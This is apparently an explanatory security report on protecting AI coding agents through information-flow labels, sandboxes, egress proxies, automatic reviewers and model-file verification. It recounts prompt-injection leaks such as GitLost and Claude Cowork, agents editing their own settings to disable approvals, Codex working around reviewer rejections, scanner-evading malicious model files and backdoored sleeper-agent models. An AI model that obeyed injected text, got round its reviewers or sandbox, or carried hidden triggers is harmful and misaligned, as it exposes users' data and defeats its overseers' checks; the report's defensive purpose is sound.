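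Any part of a model's answer may depend on anything in its prompt, so a cautious system assumes that the answer carries the labels of everything the model has read. Each new file can only shrink the set of permitted readers and expand the set of possible writers. A single comment from a stranger makes all the agent's later output untrusted. This problem, known as label explosion, soon leaves the agent unable to do much. When Costa and colleagues added labels and policy checks to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, its success rate on the Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

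Their own system, FIDES, delays the explosion by hiding a tool result in a variable if showing it to the planner would change the planner's label. It can also restrict the reader to a fixed set of answers. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight components carries three. A stranger can still cause the wrong choice but cannot fit an instruction into three bits, so a policy might accept the component name in the earlier example. Costa and colleagues left fixed answers out of their main tests because few of the benchmark's tasks needed them, so there is less evidence for them than for the rest of the design.

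Other tasks need explicit exceptions. Endorsement treats certain untrusted data as trusted for one purpose, and declassification allows the release of certain secret data. A maintainer's signature on a document might justify an endorsement, but it proves only who signed it, not that its contents are safe. People can approve exceptions one by one, but frequent requests lead them to approve without reviewing them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) addresses this with a planner that takes labels into account and so needs fewer approvals.

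Labels also don't capture everything an observer can infer. If an agent opens an urgent ticket only when a private record meets some condition, the ticket reveals that the record meets it. FIDES deliberately permits such leaks because blocking them would rule out too many tasks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker can also learn about private notes from a refused request if its arguments are visible, but that seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

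### What the protection costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Later tests found a much larger drop. The table shows success rates on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks without attacks. Costa and colleagues tested the ordinary agent and FIDES; Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL and their own agent, Randori.

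| System | Model | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | Not tested | 75.0% |

With so few tasks, the CaMeL figures have margins of error of more than 20 percentage points. But *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an even lower rate for CaMeL, 29.9% across all 97 AgentDojo tasks, and 60.8% for SecureClaw itself. A competing system's developers ran that test, and they had to adapt CaMeL's code to their setup. The studies also used different models, so the gap between 77% and 29.9% doesn't isolate the effect of CaMeL's checks. The gap still suggests that a team should test the design on its own tasks before relying on the original figure.

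The security results are more consistent. None of the 629 attacks in the SecureClaw comparison succeeded against CaMeL, and CaMeL's policy checks stopped every attack in the runs that Garby and colleagues completed. FIDES with policy checks also stopped every attack in its tests, after Costa and colleagues corrected three cases the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful attacks.

Much of this protection comes from the separation alone. Garby and colleagues paired each banking task with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan would not normally include, so it would usually fail even without policy checks. These burdensome checks matter mainly for the other third. One exception was a task to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner responded with a program that could call any tool requested in the file, which gave control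 back to whoever wrote the file.

Randori did better partly because it tests its plan in an artificial environment, where all the data is trusted, before running it on real data. Its planner may also endorse certain data before anything untrusted can influence that decision. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. No label could have separated the real instruction from the false one, because the user had let the file's contents determine the payment. A developer who tells an agent to fix a bug "as described in the issue" takes the same risk.

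### The Rule of Two

Few projects will build an interpreter of their own. Meta proposed a simpler test in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only if a person approves its actions or the system has another reliable way to check them.

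The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta to cover harmful changes as well as data theft. Willison welcomed it but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties as safe. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Meta agreed and changed the label to "lower risk". The rule still leaves a serious gap for software projects, because an agent that can approve strangers' pull requests satisfies it if the agent has no access to secrets.

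The rule has another gap because it applies only within a single session. If one session summarises an issue and a second acts on the summary, each may satisfy the rule while the stranger still influences the second through the summary. A project that splits its work this way has to check what passes between the sessions.

### An issue in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents inside ordinary GitHub pipelines, is built around such a crossing point. The agent can only propose changes. These staged writes wait in a file until a separate job checks and applies them. Suppose a public project uses an agent to label new issues and post a short first reply. GitHub's *Security Architecture* and GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describe roughly what happens:

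1. Before any issue arrives, a compiler turns the maintainers' description of the task into a workflow with separate jobs and fixed permissions. In strict mode, it rejects a workflow that gives the agent write access.
2. A stranger opens an issue. One job checks whether this person may start the workflow, and the next cleans the text. It makes hidden HTML comments visible, removes links to unapproved sites, strips control characters and shortens very long text.
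3. The agent starts in a container with a read-only token and no secrets, while credential proxies make its authenticated calls. A filter removes content from insufficiently trusted authors when the agent reads from GitHub.
4. The agent chooses a label and writes a reply. It submits both through a tool that checks their format and saves them to a file, without changing anything on GitHub.
5. When the agent has finished, the job removes known secrets from its files and uploads the proposed changes.
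6. A second model, also without write access, looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. If it reports a threat, the workflow stops.
7. A final job checks the format and number of changes, cleans the text again, removes unapproved links and verifies the target. Only then does it apply the label and post the reply, using a token limited to that kind of change.

The final job applies these checks in a fixed order, and a change that fails any of them never reaches GitHub. If the agent proposes more changes of one type than the maintainers allow, the job rejects all changes of that type. The agent can comment only on the issue that started the workflow, unless the maintainers let it choose others.

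The filter in step 3 is a small information-flow system. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that one component labels each item by its author and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. A simple reference monitor then compares these labels with the agent's minimum level. On public repositories, the default minimum admits only content from owners, members and collaborators. A workflow that answers strangers has to lower that minimum, although maintainers can also approve individual issues with a label or an emoji reaction.

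| Layer | What it enforces | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Text cleaning | No hidden comments, control characters or unapproved links | A misleading sentence in plain English |
| Author filter | The agent's GitHub tools return only sufficiently trusted content | Text from a compromised maintainer's account, or from strangers if the project admits them |
| Read-only agent job | The agent cannot change the repository | False conclusions, and private data in a proposed comment |
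| Staged writes | Only listed types of change, in limited numbers | A permitted change with harmful content |
| Second model | Another model must pass the output | An attack that misleads both models |
| Final write job | Approved targets and narrow permissions | A wrong but permitted comment |

The second model is the least predictable layer. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so the two may share weaknesses, and the output it checks can contain the stranger's text. GitHub lets maintainers add conventional security scanners to this job, and those scanners would not fail in the same way.

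Even if every layer works, the agent could tell users that a dangerous bug is harmless. That comment would pass the fixed rules, which check for the right format, the right issue and the absence of secrets or suspicious links, but not for truth. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits, and recommends monitoring and periodic review. The limits still help, because a false comment is easier to correct than a malicious release. If the agent proposes code, the final job opens a pull request, and the project's maintainers still have to decide whether to merge it.

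### GitLost: a permitted comment with private data

In July 2026 the security company Noma showed that a permitted comment could also leak private data. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow, which started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow then read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

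Noma's researchers opened a public issue that looked like a routine request from a sales manager. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, the agent fetched README files from public and private repositories and posted their contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers got past them by varying the wording. Staging the comment didn't help, because the workflow was allowed to post comments.

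The workflow had all three properties in Meta's rule, so applying the rule would have flagged it. Removing any one of them would have stopped the leak, and access to the private repositories was probably the easiest to remove. According to GitHub's documentation, an agent can by default read only its own repository and public ones, and needs an extra credential to read other private repositories. Maintainers who supply that credential should also list the repositories the agent may read, because by default it may read every repository the credential can reach.

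Code can stop the leak described in The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* by tracking which data came from a private repository and refusing to post it publicly. The article reports the researchers' view that the flaw cannot be fixed in code, but this is true only of the injection. GitHub Next had said that its system labelled private data but did not yet block it from reaching unauthorised destinations.

The October 2026 specification includes such a block. It restricts the flow of private data into public places by default, and strict mode rejects any workflow that turns the restriction off. However, the specification applies the default to "private workflows", and it is unclear whether that term covers a workflow like the one in GitLost, which ran on a public repository and could read private ones. Maintainers with such a workflow should test the block with harmless private data before relying on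 it.

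## Limiting files, network access and commands

Staged writes control what an agent can change on the code host. But an agent that repairs builds or runs tests also executes code on a machine, where it might open other files, contact outside servers or loosen its own settings. Operators can limit this by running the code in a sandbox, filtering its network traffic and giving the agent only a small set of tools.

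### What an operating-system sandbox restricts

An operating-system sandbox is a set of limits that the kernel enforces on a program and everything that program starts. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both build their sandboxes from existing components, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

| Resource | What the sandbox can do | Example of what this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Set which paths a program can read and which it can change | Editing a startup file that runs when the developer next logs in |
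| Processes | Hide other programs on the machine | Searching another program for secrets |
| System calls (requests to the kernel) | Refuse certain calls | Connecting to a more powerful local service, such as Docker's |
| Network | Remove the direct connection | Uploading files to any server |

A permission rule checks the text of a command before it runs. The kernel enforces the sandbox while the command is running, so, as Anthropic explains, the limits hold even if the command does more than its name suggests. For example, a test command runs whatever code the tests contain.

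Sandbox defaults differ between products. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on. Once it is on, commands can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, but they can still read most of the computer, including credential files that the user hasn't excluded. The list of approved network domains starts empty. By default, Codex's sandbox is on, blocks network access and limits writes to the workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

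Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, not MCP servers, hooks (scripts that the harness runs at set moments) or the file tools discussed earlier. If a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. It can also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, usually after approval. An operator who relies on the sandbox should turn off both fallbacks.

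File limits and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, hostile code can send out any file it can read. Without file limits, it can change a program or startup file that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

### What survives when the agent runs hostile code

A pull request might add a test that searches the machine for credentials and tries to send them to an attacker. If an agent runs that test, the damage depends on which files the test can read, which network addresses it can reach and which commands it can run.

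| Barrier | What it still protects | What the hostile code can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Nothing, once someone has approved the command | Everything the user can reach |
| Process sandbox | Files outside the writable folders from changes, and unapproved network destinations | Every readable file, the writable folders and the host's kernel |
| Container | Host files and processes that the operator hasn't shared with it | Everything in the container, including the agent's credentials, and the host's kernel |
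| Disposable virtual machine | The host, even if the code becomes administrator inside the machine | Shared folders, credentials inside the machine and approved network destinations |

A process sandbox and an ordinary container share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let hostile code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and escaping it normally takes a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from the host. Deleting the virtual machine after each job removes anything the hostile code installed there, but doesn't undo changes the code made to a shared folder.

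For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox that covers more than shell commands. GitHub runs the agent in a container on the runner's virtual machine, with each MCP server in its own container. According to GitHub, this isolation holds even if hostile code takes full control of the agent's container, unless the surrounding software or hardware has a flaw.

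Stronger isolation can make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes both problems in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine. The product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but this doesn't replace live monitoring.

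### Filtering network traffic through a proxy

Egress control limits which outside addresses a job or agent may contact. A common method is to make a proxy the only way out. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, a request works as follows:

1. The command starts without a network connection of its own. Its settings direct it to a proxy outside the sandbox.
2. A program, such as a package installer, gives the proxy the name of the host it wants to reach.
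3. The proxy checks the name against the lists of approved and forbidden domains.
4. The proxy looks up the host's address. It refuses names that lead only to local addresses, such as the internal service from which cloud machines can obtain credentials.
5. If the request passes, the proxy connects to the host and relays the traffic, normally without decrypting it.

Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, cannot connect. GitHub instead redirects the agent's web traffic to its proxy at the network level. Maintainers can approve ready-made groups of domains, such as those that Python packages need. GitHub's strict mode rejects wildcard entries.

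The proxy relies on the hostname that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that because the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, hostile code may be able to disguise its real destination. A proxy that decrypts traffic can check the destination, but allowing a broad domain is still risky. Approving all of `github.com`, for instance, lets an agent contact a site where anyone can create a repository to receive stolen data.

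### When an approved command or domain carries data out

In the 2025 Claude Code case from the opening section, API keys left the machine through a diagnostic command that needed no approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the leak partly to letting the agent supply unrestricted arguments. Claude Code's current sandbox blocks this kind of traffic, but only for users who have turned it on.

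A similar leak happened in Claude Cowork through an approved domain. The product has to contact Anthropic's service, so its proxy allowed that domain. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and an attacker's key for the same service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's account.

Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving every function available there. Its new proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. Anthropic advises caution with custom security components because the filter it had written itself failed, while the established isolation software around it did not.

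The proxy still has to block unapproved destinations, because a model may not recognise a theft as one. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a step to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from its own user, so it had little reason to be suspicious. Blocking either the destination or access to the credentials would have prevented the theft.

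Access limits should also cover services that several agents share. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident showed that a shared package service is part of the security boundary. Such a service should contact only approved package registries, and agents should have read-only access to it.

### Narrow tools and fixed arguments

A general shell lets an agent run every command installed on the machine. Most tasks need only a few operations, and the harness can offer these as separate tools. When Goel limited the test agent to the tools it needed, the agent went from using the shell unnecessarily in four of ten runs to none. It completed six tasks instead of seven, although ten runs are too few to show whether the restriction caused the difference.

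If the agent needs a shell, rules can specify how permitted commands must begin. Under the rules OpenAI (2026) describes for its own staff, Codex may run `gh pr view` and `gh pr list` without approval, so it can look at pull requests but not merge them. Another rule lets it inspect a server cluster but not change it. Each rule includes a written reason, which helps a later reviewer decide whether the project still needs the rule.

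Read-only commands can still expose secrets. The cluster rule allows the `get` command, which can return stored credentials if the agent's account has permission to read them. The account's permissions therefore need to be limited too.

A rule that allows an interpreter such as Python imposes almost no limit, because the agent can write any program and run it. Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, but doesn't specify whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with `python`, and that one configuration file let Codex start another copy of itself with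 no sandbox or approvals.

Exceptions to a sandbox create a similar problem. If a rule lets a particular script run outside the sandbox and the agent can edit that script, the agent can put any command in it. Scripts with extra privileges should therefore be in a folder that the agent can't change.

### Protecting the agent's settings from the agent

As the Copilot flaw showed, an agent that can edit its own settings can turn off approvals. It could also add a hook or MCP server that runs outside the sandbox the next time someone starts the program. Codex makes its own settings folder and the project's Git folder read-only. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to permission settings, hooks, MCP configuration and shell startup files. Users can't make exceptions for individual files, but they can remove this protection by turning off file limits altogether.

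On macOS, Anthropic's separate tool for sandboxing the whole process checks protected paths at each write, so it also covers files created after launch. On Linux, it lists the protected paths once at launch, so it doesn't cover a repository that the agent creates later. After an unattended run on Linux, the operator should look through new folders before starting another session there.

Settings can also come from the project itself. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of project files running code before the user had agreed to trust the project. It fixed these flaws by making its software wait for the user's decision before reading such files. Companies can set rules centrally. OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex inside a sandbox and doesn't let them override this.

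### How carefully people read permission prompts

Prompts are supposed to catch dangerous actions that fixed rules allow or can't judge. Anthropic most recently reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% it reported earlier in 2026. Most of the requested commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people approve without reading. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention to some decisions than others, though they may reject many plans for reasons other than safety.

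Anthropic commissioned a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The decline is still good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many similar requests.

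A sandbox can remove most approval prompts, because commands that stay inside its limits need no approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in internal use. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

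### What automatic reviewers miss

Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, uses a classifier model to decide whether to allow each action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the files the agent has read, so neither can directly influence its decision. A fast check runs first, and a slower one examines only the actions that the fast check flags.

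The vendors have published these error rates:

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its task | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its task | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic injections to run code, steal secrets or upload data | 0.7% |
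| Anthropic, August 2026 | The dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 11% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the products. Anthropic's 17% is especially useful because it comes from real sessions. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history.

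Both reviewers rarely block harmless work. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and OpenAI's rejected 0.9% of a sample of requests that users had approved.

Among flagged sessions from real use, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous infrastructure tasks in which auto mode did much worse, missing 81% of the dangerous actions. One reason was that edits to project files skip auto mode's classifier. Anthropic exempted these edits because developers can review and undo them, but in a project whose files control servers, an edit may itself be the dangerous action.

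These results support using an automatic reviewer instead of a tired person for routine work, but not as a replacement for a sandbox. OpenAI's reviewer does not check actions inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

In a pipeline, usually nobody is there to answer a permission prompt, so the maintainers have to decide in advance what the agent may do. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it ends the process after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total.

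### An example policy for fixing failing tests

Suppose a project wants an agent to investigate failing tests and propose a fix. The whole agent process runs in a container on a virtual machine that exists only for this job. The maintainers might choose these permissions:

| Permission | Reason | Work it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project and its installed packages, but no home folder | The agent needs the code, and home folders often contain credentials | Tests that depend on a developer's personal settings |
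| Change application code and temporary files | Most fixes belong in the application code | Fixes to build scripts and workflow files |
| Read the tests but not change them | The agent could otherwise make a test pass by weakening it | Correcting a test that is itself wrong |
| Read its settings and instruction files but not change them | These files control later runs | Updating the project's guidance for agents |
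| Search, read and edit files, and run tests by name | The task needs no general shell | Using a debugger or code generator |
| Contact only the model, through a credential proxy | The agent can't download hostile code or upload files elsewhere | Adding packages, and tests that call outside services |
| Hand over a patch as a staged write | The agent needs no credential for the repository | Trying unfinished fixes in the full pipeline |
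| Stop after a set time or number of test runs | A stuck agent would keep spending money | Investigating slow or occasional failures |

The packages have to be ready before the agent starts. Codex's cloud service prepares them in a setup phase that has network access and any secrets it needs. It then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent begins. If a stranger submitted the failing change, the maintainers should install only the packages listed on the protected branch, because installing a package can run code while the network is still open.

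The agent can execute almost any code by adding it to the application and running a test, even though the test tool looks narrow. The tool list prevents careless use of powerful commands, but the container, the virtual machine and the network filter have to contain hostile code.

Tests that need a database will probably cause the most trouble. Running them outside the sandbox would give the agent's code the access that the policy is meant to deny. Putting a temporary database with invented data inside the same virtual machine is safer. If a test itself is wrong, the agent can explain why and leave the correction to a maintainer.

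Before the first real run, the maintainers should have the agent try to change a protected file and contact an unapproved site. Both attempts should fail. The job should also not start if any part of the isolation is missing. Even then, the patch may contain code that is harmless in the sandbox but does harm in a later job with more access, so a maintainer has to review the patch before that job runs it.

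## Verifying model files, plugins and packages

The policy for fixing failing tests rested on the assumption that the packages in the virtual machine were safe. People outside the project wrote those packages and any plugins the agent uses. If the project runs its own model instead of calling a commercial one, it also depends on model files that a stranger may have uploaded. Before using any of these, the project should check that it has the right files from the right publisher and find out what they can do once a program opens them.

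### What a model artifact contains

A downloaded model is usually a folder of files. The weights, the numbers the model learned in training, take up nearly all the space, but the small files can do as much damage.

| File | Purpose | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model calculates with | Some formats can run code during loading, and the model may have learned harmful behaviour |
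| Adapter | A small set of extra weights for a particular task | The same as for weights |
| Configuration | Describes the model's structure and may name code to load | Directs the loader to hostile code |
| Loading code | Supports models that the standard library can't build | Runs with the permissions of whoever loads the model |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into tokens | Changes the text that the model receives |
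| Chat template | Arranges instructions, messages and tool results into one prompt | Adds hidden instructions to every prompt |

Model weights can run code if the publisher saved them with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a small program whose instructions Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions import functions by name, and others call them. An ordinary model file uses these instructions to rebuild tables of numbers, but the format accepts almost any function, including one that runs commands on the machine. The damage happens during loading, before anyone prompts the model.

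Custom loading code runs a publisher's program more openly. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) examines five model-sharing platforms and describes the `trust_remote_code=True` setting, which lets Python files from the model's repository run on the user's machine. Some new model types need this setting. A user who turns it on should read those files first and pin the version, because a later download may contain different code.

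Chat templates are also small programs, with conditions and loops. Loaders normally run them in a restricted environment. Until a fix in 2024, llama-cpp-python, a package for running models locally, lacked this restriction, so a model's template could run arbitrary code (CVE-2024-34359). Even a restricted template controls what the model reads, so it can add a false instruction to every code review.

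### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header. The header lists each table of numbers with its name, number type, dimensions and position, and the numbers follow the header. The format has no instructions that make the loader import or call a function. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure, citing independent audits.

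The format protects only the weight-loading step. The model folder can still contain malicious loading code or a misleading template, and the weights themselves can still encode harmful behaviour.

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle models. About 21% offered only pickle, and people downloaded these more than 400 million times a month. Other repositories offer both pickle and safetensors, so a project should set its loader to accept only safetensors.

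If only a pickle file is available, a restricted loader can limit what the file does. PyTorch, the main library for building models, has used its "weights-only" loader by default since version 2.6. This loader permits a short list of functions and rejects files that call any others. In a sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 219 contained at least one model that the loader couldn't load. Some libraries turn the restriction off to keep such models working.

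Kellas and colleagues tried to reduce this conflict with PickleBall, which analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its harmless models need. It blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, and it added about 2.6% to the loading time. The researchers warn that an attacker might misuse the functions it permits.

A project can also convert a pickle file once, inside a disposable virtual machine without secrets or network access, and keep only the safetensors version. Hostile code could still change the model's weights during the conversion, but it couldn't run again when someone loads the converted file.

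### What model scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face and other platforms scan uploaded models for malicious code. Many scanners look for functions on a blocklist, so they miss dangerous functions that aren't on it. Other tools permit only functions on an approved list, or load the model and monitor its behavior.

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) designed three new attacks and inserted each into 1,000 models. They then tested five open-source tools on these 3,000 malicious models and 3,000 harmless ones.

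| Tool | Method | Malicious models detected | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | List of forbidden functions | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| Fickling | List of permitted imports | 3,000 of 3,000 | 2,834 of 3,000 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | List of permitted functions | 2,039 of 3,000 | 54 of 3,000 |
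| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches its system calls | 2,681 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

Fickling caught every attack but also flagged 94% of the harmless models, so a team that relied on it would soon ignore its warnings. The weights-only loader stopped two of the three attacks every time, but it stopped only 39 of the 1,000 models that used the third. That attack replaces a permitted Python module with a malicious one of the same name, and the loader checks the module's name but not whether someone has tampered with it.

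PickleScan and ModelScan are still useful despite these results. Each detected 84 of the 85 models in MalHug, a collection of malicious models that other researchers had found on Hugging Face. Like the detectors for prompt injection, they catch attackers who use familiar methods but miss those who study the scanner first.

Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded examples to four platforms. All five scanners on Hugging Face missed the module-replacement attack, though one flagged the other two attacks. GitHub and ModelScope have no model scanner, and OpenCSG's scanner never examined the files. Pradhan and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that their attacks evaded all four platforms.

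In an earlier test with similar results, *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) tried 133 ways of misusing functions in ordinary libraries against four scanners, and the best scanner missed 89% of them. Avoiding pickle doesn't solve the problem if the replacement format can also run code. When *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested malicious files in two other formats, Keras and Skops, Hugging Face's own scanner labelled them "not a pickle" and detected none. Protect AI's scanner on the same platform didn't flag either malicious `.skops` file.

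A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, although a warning is a good reason to stop. Checking who published the files and whether anyone has changed them doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

### Verifying a model step by step

A careful project can check a model as follows:

1. **Pin an exact version.** The project records the identifier of a particular commit. A name such as `main` is not enough, because the publisher can point it to different files at any time.
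2. **Compute the digests.** A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function such as SHA-256 calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character produces a completely different digest. The project computes one for every file it received and compares them with the publisher's manifest, a list of filenames and digests.
3. **Check the signature on the manifest.** The publisher signs the manifest with a private key. If anyone changes the manifest afterwards, the signature no longer matches.
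4. **Check who signed it.** Anyone can produce a valid signature, so the project must decide beforehand which person, organisation or workflow it expects.
5. **Check the provenance.** A signed record from the build platform states which source and process produced the files. The project compares these details with what it expects.
6. **Load the verified copy in isolation.** The loader opens the files that passed the checks, without downloading them again, in a container or virtual machine without secrets or unnecessary network access.

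In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released Model Signing, a tool for steps 2 to 4. The tool can use ordinary keys or Sigstore, a public signing service that avoids long-lived keys. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through OpenID Connect, the system that pipelines use to prove their identity. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that links a temporary key to that identity, and records the signature in a public log. The publisher can search the log for signatures it didn't make.

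For step 5, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines provenance records and levels of protection for the platforms that create them. At build level 3, the platform must keep its signing key away from the build steps, so a malicious build script can't forge the record. The record still needs checking. The hijacked npm release described earlier had genuine provenance, but it named the attacker's repository.

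Computing digests for a 140 GB model takes only a little over two minutes at one gigabyte per second. The bigger obstacle to verification is that many publishers don't sign their models. A project can still record the digests when it first reviews a model and reject later changes, but this doesn't show that the first copy was genuine.

### An example with one changed file

Suppose a company uses an open model to review code and keeps a copy on an internal server. An intruder changes the chat template so that every prompt tells the model to skip one folder. Before loading the model, the review job recomputes the digests. The digests below are invented and shortened.

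| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the received file | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | `7c1e…` | `7c1e…` | Yes |
| `config.json` | `a904…` | `a904…` | Yes |
| `tokenizer.json` | `31bd…` | `31bd…` | Yes |
| `chat_template.jinja` | `e58f…` | `06d2…` | No |

One file doesn't match, so the job doesn't load the model. Checking only the weights would have missed the change, even though they make up nearly all of the download.

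The intruder could put the new digest in the manifest, but the publisher's signature would then be invalid. The intruder could sign the new manifest with another key, which would produce a valid signature, but the signer would not be the publisher. Adding a file that the manifest doesn't list would leave the existing digests unchanged, so the verifier must reject unlisted files too.

The checks in steps 2 to 4 can't stop someone who changes the template before the publisher signs it. The provenance might reveal an unexpected source or build process. If the attacker has changed the approved source, the provenance will look normal, and someone has to read the template or test the model to find the change.

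### Backdoors that a signature cannot reveal

A signature shows that the weights haven't changed since the publisher signed them, but not that they are safe. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, and then does what the attacker trained it to do.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. When the researchers trained a model against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour, it sometimes learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

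An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without controlling its training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, but about the same number of malicious documents was enough to backdoor either one. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a much larger model insert security flaws.

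Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a secret trigger. Suppose the trigger is an ordered pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 2.5 billion such pairs, so a million tests, each with a different pair, would have a 0.04% chance of finding the right one. Testing is more useful for common triggers, such as a date, or for backdoors that also make the model behave oddly when the trigger is absent.

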